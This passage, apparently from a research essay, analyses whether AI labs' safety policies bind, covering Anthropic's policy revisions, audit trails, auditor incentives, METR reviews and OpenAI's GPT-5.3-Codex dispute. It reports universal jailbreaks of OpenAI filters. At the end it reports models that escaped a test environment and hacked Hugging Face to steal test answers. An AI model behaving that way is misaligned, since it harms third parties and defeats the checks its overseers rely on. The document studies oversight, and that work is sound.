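| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; fewer staff see unredacted reports | Must disclose that it has redacted a report |

In two of the early changes, Anthropic relaxed a requirement after missing it. When it released version 2.0, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. It doubled the interval, arguing that short intervals led to rushed testing. It had also failed to design one set of tests to establish the safety margin that the old policy required, and the new version dropped the specific margin. Anthropic said the lapses posed minimal risk, and outsiders know about them only because it reported them.

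Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to the stricter ASL-3 security standard. Under the old standard, the only insiders Anthropic didn't have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, not an employee stealing the model. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic made the change about a week before the standard first applied.

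### Version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its risk policy and separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It moved the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither duty applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic would lose the most customers by delaying.

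Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new version when announcing it. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. And the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

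Anthropic also said the old policy had led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests, to meet the ASL-3 standard. If so, the policy was binding in 2025. The company added that it had met the standard at reasonable cost, but that the next levels looked far more expensive.

Anthropic's staff put more emphasis on competition. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", Gallagher reports. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result.

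Karnofsky's argument fits the evidence that some banks underreported their risk when they were short of capital. If a rule makes an unwelcome result very expensive, the company has a reason to avoid the measurement that could produce it. Relaxing the rule could therefore lead the company to report more honestly, but it would also make the company less likely to stop.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when it would be dangerous. Gallagher points out that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described similar retreats across the industry as a "moving goalpost".

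Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it was not already breaking the rule it rewrote. But it could see that it was getting close to them. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but warned that it was getting harder to rule out a crossing with confidence.

### A threshold that moved and was then met

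The threshold for AI research shows why researchers need to read definitions closely. Under version 3.4, one way Anthropic can cross it is if AI progress doubles in speed, at least partly because AI is doing the research. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

Suppose capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year and would now improve by only 5 without AI's help, but still improve by 10 with it. AI has doubled the pace from what it would otherwise have been, but the pace is no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic says it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and a steady pace would not be evidence of that.

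The revision took effect on 8 July 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

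Anthropic made the definition harder to meet when it was already close to meeting it, which looks like an attempt to avoid the threshold, but its next step suggests otherwise. On 10 November it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its forecasts and overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. If it had been determined to avoid the threshold, it could have waited for more data.

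If Karnofsky is right, we should expect this candour, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold was now less burdensome. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to respond with security research, closer monitoring of its internal AI development and outside review of its risk reports. The old policy might have required a halt until Anthropic had much stronger security, a requirement it had never fully defined. So the announcement is evidence of honest reporting, but it can't show that Anthropic would have made the same determination when doing so might have required a halt.

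Anthropic can still pause when it chooses, as version 3.1 made explicit. It did so later in November, when it announced a six-week delay (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

### A second document for California

California law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which might have made it harder for Anthropic to break its promises. But shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The promise to pause was in the voluntary policy, and Anthropic removed it less than two months after the law took effect.

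Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimise legal commitments. Anthropic says that its voluntary policy covers only its most important measures against catastrophic risk, and that it deals with differing legal requirements elsewhere. Keeping the two separate may also allow more ambitious goals, because a company that faces penalties for missing any published goal will publish only goals it is sure to reach.

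Researchers therefore have to track both documents. If a company moves a promise from the legally enforceable text to the voluntary one, the promise becomes easier to break even if its wording doesn't change. Researchers who compare successive versions of only one document could miss this.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

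OpenAI's requirements apply unless it invokes the exception, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay arises only if it has good evidence about its competitors. OpenAI's version is easier to check because outsiders can look for the public acknowledgement, but OpenAI decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, also notes that OpenAI's leaders can accept the risk that remains after safeguards, on the advice of an internal safety group.

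OpenAI loosened other parts of the framework in the new version too. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research subjects. But it also clarified what evidence staff must collect about safeguards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, which Samadi describes as aligning its practices with Californian and European law.

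Google DeepMind made its commitments depend on rivals in more general terms. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The framework doesn't specify what would trigger this exception or require Google to announce that it has used it, so an outsider couldn't tell whether Google was using the exception or breaching the framework. Later versions covered more risks, including manipulation and risks from models used only inside the company. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind for these additions but recommends that it reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments".

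The three companies' exceptions could also reinforce one another, because if one company relaxes its safeguards, the others gain grounds to relax theirs. OpenAI's exception requires it to stay more protective than the rival, which limits this effect but would still permit several small reductions in its safeguards.

### Telling learning from escape

Companies should sometimes change their rules, especially in a field where they are still working out how to test for danger. But a looser policy doesn't by itself show whether the company learned that a rule was useless or dropped it because it had become burdensome.

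Requiring advance notice of changes reduces what a company can gain by rewriting a rule. In the release-date example, the developer decides on day 95 to drop a rule that would hold its model until day 130. If amendments take effect only after 35 days, the developer gains nothing by rewriting the rule. With ten days' notice, it can release on day 105, so the old rule still delays the release by five days and costs $0.5 million. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy no later than the day the version takes effect, so it can change the policy without notice. It announced version 3.0 on the day that version took effect.

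A rule change is also more likely to reflect learning if the company recorded its reason before the rule became inconvenient. Anthropic had warned since 2024 that it might lower its safeguards if rivals ignored theirs, so its argument about competition was not new in 2026. But an old reason doesn't prove that a change reflects learning. JPMorgan's staff had started work on their new risk model in 2011, before the breach, because they thought the old one overstated risk. The bank then rushed the new model into use while the office was over its limit.

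A policy that has been tightened as well as loosened is also reassuring, but only if the tightened rules cost about as much to follow as the loosened ones did. Anthropic has tightened its policy repeatedly since 2023. Most of the recent tightening concerns reports, reviews and published goals, while the most important loosening concerns when it must stop. Publishing a report every few months costs far less than halting a model. The goals do have dates, and the company promises to try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives the goals Anthropic has completed or significantly changed. The company completed one, on finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, almost three months early.

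The most convincing sign that a policy binds is that changes need approval from someone who can refuse and doesn't profit from them. A borrower that wants to loosen a loan covenant needs its lender's consent, and usually has to offer something in return. Anthropic's board approves amendments to its risk policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. The trustees must approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports, but the policy gives them no veto over amendments.

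## Internal records and the auditors who read them

A company's internal records may show what it would have done without its policy, which other methods have to estimate. JPMorgan's limit logs, for example, let investigators count more than 330 breaches and see how managers responded. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports can also read unpublished material.

The most useful internal record is an audit trail, a set of time-stamped, hard-to-alter records that show who decided what and when.

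### Following one release

Suppose the developer in the release-date example also promises not to release a model that answers more than 5 of 100 dangerous requests. The developer's audit trail might look like this.

| Day | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 | The safety committee sets the limit at 5 dangerous answers in 100 |
| 40 | The head of product plans the launch for day 100 |
| 95 | An engineer tests version 7, which gives 12 dangerous answers |
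| 97 | The head of product requests an exception to launch version 7 on day 100 |
| 98 | The chief risk officer refuses and records her reasons |
| 130 | An engineer tests version 8, which gives 3 dangerous answers |
| 130 | The chief executive approves the release of version 8 |

The head of product chose a date before anyone knew the test result and then tried to keep it. After the refusal, the company improved the model and waited thirty days, which cost it $18 million. This is strong evidence that the policy changed the decision, but an auditor should still look for other causes of the delay, such as advice from the company's lawyers.

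Small changes to the trail would suggest something quite different.

| Change to the trail | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Version 7 launches on day 100, and the risk officer approves the exception on day 103 | Staff overrode the rule and sought permission afterwards |
| The risk officer approves the exception on day 98 without giving a reason | Staff followed the procedure, but the limit did not hold back the release |
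| The committee raises the limit to 15 on day 96 | The company rewrote the rule to fit the result |
| The last test is of version 7, but the company releases version 8 | Nobody tested the model that customers received |
| The test runs have the numbers 1, 2 and 4 | Somebody may have deleted a failed run |

An audit trail can also make a binding policy look as if it doesn't bind. If a product could launch on day 100 but managers know that testing will last until day 130, they may plan the launch for day 130 from the start. Nobody then requests an exception, although the policy has delayed the launch by thirty days. An auditor would have to find the earlier date elsewhere, perhaps in a sales forecast or an advertising contract.

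All of this depends on staff being unable to tidy up the records later. One safeguard uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

fₜ = H(entryₜ, fₜ₋₁)

Each entry in the log has a fingerprint, a hash computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint. If somebody changes the test result from day 95, every later fingerprint changes too. A company that sends its latest fingerprint to an outsider each evening therefore can't secretly change entries from previous days. But it can still enter a false result, or agree to an exception by telephone and not record it.

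### How drug inspectors find a missing test

Since 1997, a US regulation called Part 11 has required drug manufacturers to keep audit trails for many of their electronic records. The computer must record when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. The manufacturer must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself. Other rules require laboratories to keep complete data from every test of a drug, including tests that the drug failed.

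Much of this testing uses chromatography, in which an instrument separates a sample into its ingredients and measures each one. According to the FDA's 2018 guidance on data integrity, the audit trail for a run should include the user's name, the date and time, and the settings used to interpret the data. If somebody reprocesses the data, the trail should also include the reason.

An inspector can compare the instrument's list of runs with the results in the batch report. If the instrument ran nine samples and the report contains six, the laboratory has to explain the other three. Inspectors also look for files named "test" or "trial", shared passwords, changes to the computer's clock and periods when somebody switched off the audit trail. They can also check records from other equipment, because someone who deletes a chromatography file may forget that the scales logged the sample too.

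In January 2014 the FDA banned a Ranbaxy factory in Toansa, India, from supplying the American market. Inspectors had found staff retesting failed materials until they got acceptable results, without reporting or investigating the failures. Retesting is sometimes proper, since a broken instrument or a badly prepared sample might have caused the failure. But a US court ruled in a 1993 case against Barr Laboratories that a company has to investigate a failed result and can't discard it just because a later test passed.

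AI developers' tests leave similar traces. The system that schedules jobs on the developer's computers records when each test started and which version of the model it used. An auditor could compare those records with the results in the system card. However, developers run thousands of tests while building a model, and most are experiments with no bearing on release. The framework would have to specify in advance which tests count, or the developer could describe any failed test as an experiment.

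### Documents from lawsuits

A lawsuit can force a company to open its records. In 2009 Swaroop Vedula and colleagues used internal documents from litigation over the epilepsy drug gabapentin to study 20 trials of its unapproved uses, 12 of which the companies had published. In eight of those 12, the main outcome in the publication differed from the one in the trial's original plan, a difference that readers could not have discovered from the published articles alone.

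Internal documents released in court cases are good evidence of what happened in a particular company, but poor evidence of how often it happens. Suppose 1,000 companies have a safety policy and 50 of them have broken it. If 20% of the companies that broke their policy end up in court, compared with 1% of the rest, researchers will get documents from about 20 companies. About half of those will have broken their policy, compared with one in 20 of all the companies.

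The documents from each case are a selection too. Lawyers request the files they expect to help their side and quote the most damaging sentences. An engineer's worried email may reflect a view that colleagues considered and rejected for good reasons. The public documents can also understate the problem, because a company with very damaging files has a strong reason to settle before they become public. And once staff have seen their colleagues' emails read out in court, they may start making difficult decisions by telephone, leaving no written record.

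Regular audits avoid some of these problems, because an auditor can examine routine decisions as well as disasters. But the auditor has to be willing to report what the records contain.

### When the plant pays its auditor

The best evidence on that question comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large polluting plants must have an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and could hire a different one the following year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

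The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system, they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and assigned them to plants at random. Engineers from independent institutions repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

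Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates, the dust and soot from a plant's chimney, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if all the violations the auditors reported were real, they had passed about 52 of every 59 plants over the limit.

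Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests their incentives were the problem, since a dishonest or incompetent firm should have behaved the same way at every plant.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory action once the regulator had accurate reports. Gujarat later began assigning auditors at random.

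A simple condition helps to explain the auditors' behaviour. An auditor who thinks only of money reports honestly if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that somebody catches a false report, L is what the auditor then loses, and G is what the auditor gains by pleasing the client. Suppose a plant pays $1,000 a year and will keep a friendly auditor for five years. An honest report of a violation then costs the auditor up to $5,000 in fees. With a 20% chance of a re-check, the penalty for a false report would have to exceed $25,000. Random assignment and central payment bring G close to zero, so even a small penalty can be enough.

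The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. The auditors measured pollution against a numerical limit, and an engineer could repeat the measurement. An auditor judging whether an AI developer's safeguards are "sufficient" has much more room to be generous, and a second auditor could honestly disagree. The studies of Responsible Care, whose auditors certified management systems, found no clear benefit from certification.

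### Companies that promise to audit themselves

Many companies rely on their own staff to check compliance. In 2010, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel published *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, a study of industrial facilities that had promised to do this under an EPA programme. The agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and fix them. The study covered facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

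Facilities were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep them if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

Surveillance helped while an explicit threat did not, perhaps because a company under threat promises an audit to get a lighter penalty and loses interest once it gets one. A company that volunteers while inspectors visit regularly has more reason to keep going. Facilities that volunteer may also have better managers, which could explain part of the difference. In either case, regulators would most like to rely on promises from companies with bad records, and those companies were among the least likely to keep them.

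### What the law requires of AI developers

California, New York and the European Union have each begun to back AI developers' frameworks with some official monitoring. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act impose their main duties on large developers of frontier models. The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models that could pose "systemic" risks, and these developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

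| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; powers to fine from 2 August 2026 |
| What companies publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework and model reports, much as in California | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to reduce risk |
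| What they send the authorities | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What they keep | Unredacted versions for five years | Unredacted versions | Documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market |
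| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company can break California's law by making false statements about its risks or by failing to follow its own framework, but the law doesn't require it to log each request for an exception or let an outsider inspect such a log. The EU's Code goes further by requiring companies that follow it to explain to the authorities why they judged a model's risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

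The American fines are small next to the cost of a delay. In the release-date example, each extra day of waiting costs the developer about $1.2 million by day 130, so avoiding a single $1 million fine would not justify waiting even one more day. Several violations, or the embarrassment of losing in court, could cost it more. An EU fine could reach $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover, which would exceed the $18 million the developer gains by releasing on day 100.

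These laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. New York's has not taken effect, and the EU has had the power to fine these developers for only four months. In California, The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI disputed the group's reading. Outsiders could argue from the public text about what the rule meant, but only internal records could show how staff had understood it before the release.

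A regulator can demand evidence only about the policy the law covers. To check stricter promises in a separate voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's, outsiders depend on evaluators the company chooses to admit.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, with growing access to the company's records. In March, METR (2026) assessed the company's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would carry out sabotage. Anthropic provided an unredacted version and other non-public evidence. METR reviewed both the 11 February version of the report and a later revision, and published both reviews so that readers can see the first version's faults even if the company corrects them.

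The next review contained a sharper disagreement. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

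METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. A yes/no record of whether the auditor accepted the company's conclusion would not have shown that the agreement depended on evidence beyond the report.

A company's own monitoring can fail for a long time without anyone noticing. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, automatic filters for dangerous content, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An auditor who regularly compared the filters' logs with the records of users' requests might have found the gap much sooner.

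Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Misalignment here means a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

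The auditors' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence suggested, which is a good reason to have auditors read the private record.

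### The factor of two

METR had much deeper access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and saw data on training, staffing and the use of AI.

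Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's staff also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Anyone who tracks only public launches misses this date, even though the model may already be helping to build its successor by then. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data, and METR neither sought nor received access to the unreleased models.

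The study let METR compare Anthropic's public writing with its private writing. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The wording mattered because the last version of its policy set a threshold at a doubling. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a true figure above two was plausible. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

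Anthropic's public sentence did not disclose that the company might already have crossed its threshold, though it may have been an honest summary of the company's best guess.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. One combined measure of test results gave an estimate of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A threshold at exactly two is hard to audit when the measurement is this imprecise.

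Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

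Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could learn from details of how the company trains its models. But the redactions would also protect Anthropic from embarrassment, and a reader cannot tell which purpose each one served. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR, which had seen the private version of the August report, called it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July.

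These reviews assessed how dangerous Anthropic's models were and how well the company supported its claims. To find out whether its policy changed a decision, an auditor would instead have to follow a release from the first planned date to the final approval. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company reviews models before staff start to use them, so the auditor could begin by checking that description against the records for one model.

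### Who audits AI companies, and who pays

In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also names SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

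Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

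METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its study of AI research but took no payment, so there was no fee like the one that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. But in the condition p × L > G, the gain from pleasing a client need not be money. An evaluator whose work depends on access has a reason to keep the company friendly. METR's published criticisms are evidence that it hasn't been too friendly, and Anthropic widened its access after several of them. But we can't tell from them what METR would do if a harsh finding were likely to end the arrangement.

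An evaluator with access to several companies depends less on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside companies might escape control. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It works on standards for such audits but does not carry them out. It has proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from limited checks over a fixed period to continuous checks that could withstand a company's attempts to deceive the auditor. By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million, mostly from philanthropic groups and individuals, including some current and former employees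 of AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but it too needs companies' cooperation to see their internal records.

Better auditors would still need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about safety are too vague to verify or disprove. She would rather have evaluators investigate the risks directly and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators' work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

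Where secrecy prevents publication, a second evaluator could repeat part of the first one's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. If twelve companies each released four major models a year and a public body funded a re-check of a random 20% of the audits, there would be about ten re-checks a year. The second evaluator would need the same unredacted records as the first, and the companies could not be allowed to choose which audits it repeated.

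## Single cases at frontier AI companies

Even with unrestricted audits, researchers would have only about a dozen AI companies to study and few occasions on which a framework required anything expensive. Most of the evidence on these frameworks therefore comes from single cases, such as a disputed release or a delayed training run. Political scientists often have to explain a single event, and many use process tracing. They list possible explanations, work out what each predicts, and look for evidence that is much more likely under one than under the others.

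### From a finding to a probability

Suppose a developer with a safety policy delays a model by a month. The policy could have caused the delay, but so could several other things.

| Explanation | What a researcher should expect to find |
|---|---|
| The policy forced the delay | A rule that already applied; a delay that starts when the rule's condition is met and ends when the company satisfies it |
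| Managers would have waited anyway | A delay that goes beyond the rule, or comes when no rule applies |
| Outsiders forced the delay | A recent incident, lawsuit or official demand; similar delays at companies without the rule |
| The model was not ready | Similar gaps before earlier models; engineers still fixing ordinary faults |

Each finding changes the odds that the rule binds:

new odds = old odds × P(finding if the rule binds) ÷ P(finding if it does not)

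Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that the rule binds. If it does, she thinks the probability of a delay is only 0.6, because the tests might finish early and make waiting unnecessary. If it doesn't, she thinks the probability is 0.3, because companies also delay models for ordinary reasons. A delay then moves the odds to 1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or two to one, which is a probability of 67%. If the company had released the model on time, the odds would have moved to 0.4 ÷ 0.7, which is a probability of 36%.

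A sceptic who started at 20% would reach only 33% after the same delay. The two probabilities are also judgments. A colleague who thinks delays are common might use 0.6 and 0.5, which would raise a starting estimate of 50% to only 55%. Researchers should publish their figures so that readers can substitute their own. They should also avoid counting the same evidence more than once, for example by treating ten news articles about one chief executive's essay as ten findings.

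In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera gave names to two especially useful kinds of evidence. An explanation that fails a "hoop test" is ruled out, although passing does not prove it. A "smoking gun" strongly supports an explanation, but its absence does little to weaken it. For safety policies, the most useful hoop test is whether the written policy required the act at all. If it didn't, the policy can hardly have forced the company to act. A smoking gun might be a dated refusal from a risk officer who cites the policy, but outsiders rarely see such records.

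### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misuse before the company offers a model with that rating to customers. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also requires safeguards against misalignment, in case the model works against its own developer.

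The Midas Project accused OpenAI of going ahead without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI didn't claim to have met that standard. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors staff use of the model, but acknowledges that the system checks activity too late to prevent harm and would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards.

OpenAI argued that it didn't need them because, on its reading, the requirement applies only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed OpenAI's full testing process without demonstrating such autonomy, and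 that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group had confirmed this.

The framework partly supports this reading. Its text already included the autonomy condition, in the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", ten months before the launch. Those words appear in the explanation of the risk, which is that a model skilled at hacking could escape OpenAI's controls if it could also act alone. If that was the reason for the safeguards, a model that can't act alone doesn't need them. The framework also calls its lists of safeguards "guidelines", which suggests that OpenAI has some discretion in applying them.

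But the list contains no autonomy condition. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

The timing also counts against OpenAI. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI predicted that its models would soon cross the High threshold, so it had at least two months to reread the rule before it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was unclear. An honest drafting error could well be noticed only when a rule first applies, but a clarification on launch day is more likely if staff had found that they could not meet the requirement in time. A researcher who started at even odds between these explanations and thought the timing twice as likely under the second would raise the second's probability to 67%. The earlier appearance of the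 autonomy condition would lower that figure.

### An unequal standard of proof

Even on OpenAI's reading, the case depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act alone for long periods. The evidence was mixed.

*Model Evaluation*, by the outside security laboratory Irregular, supports OpenAI. It found that the model completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios and was weak at long-term planning. But in OpenAI's own tests of simulated network attacks, the model completed 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, which suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers also saw it make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes.

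OpenAI treated these two uncertainties differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model's hacking skills were High, but applied the rating because it could not rule that out. For autonomy, it had no evidence yet that the model had the capability, so it did not apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, the safeguards might have been required under its own reading of the policy too.

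The misalignment rule didn't hold back the launch. Either it didn't apply, as OpenAI says, or OpenAI broke it, as its critics say.

The rules on misuse look more effective. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards for the launch included safety training and automated monitoring. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the monitors send high-risk requests to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. Users who often make such requests must verify their identity to keep full access. These measures inconvenience paying customers, including legitimate security researchers, so the framework may have been binding here. But fear of lawsuits or bad publicity could have led OpenAI to do much the same.

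The misuse rules were also flexible about which safeguards were sufficient. Testers hired to attack one of the main filters found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeated it on every example they tried. Britain's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the testers' six should not block the launch, because it had other safeguards, such as monitoring accounts for suspicious behaviour. Relying on layered defences is reasonable, but it meant that a serious failure in testing did not delay the model, and outsiders don't know what kind of failure would have delayed it.

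### After the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's autonomy defence became harder to use in July 2026. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped an internal test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.

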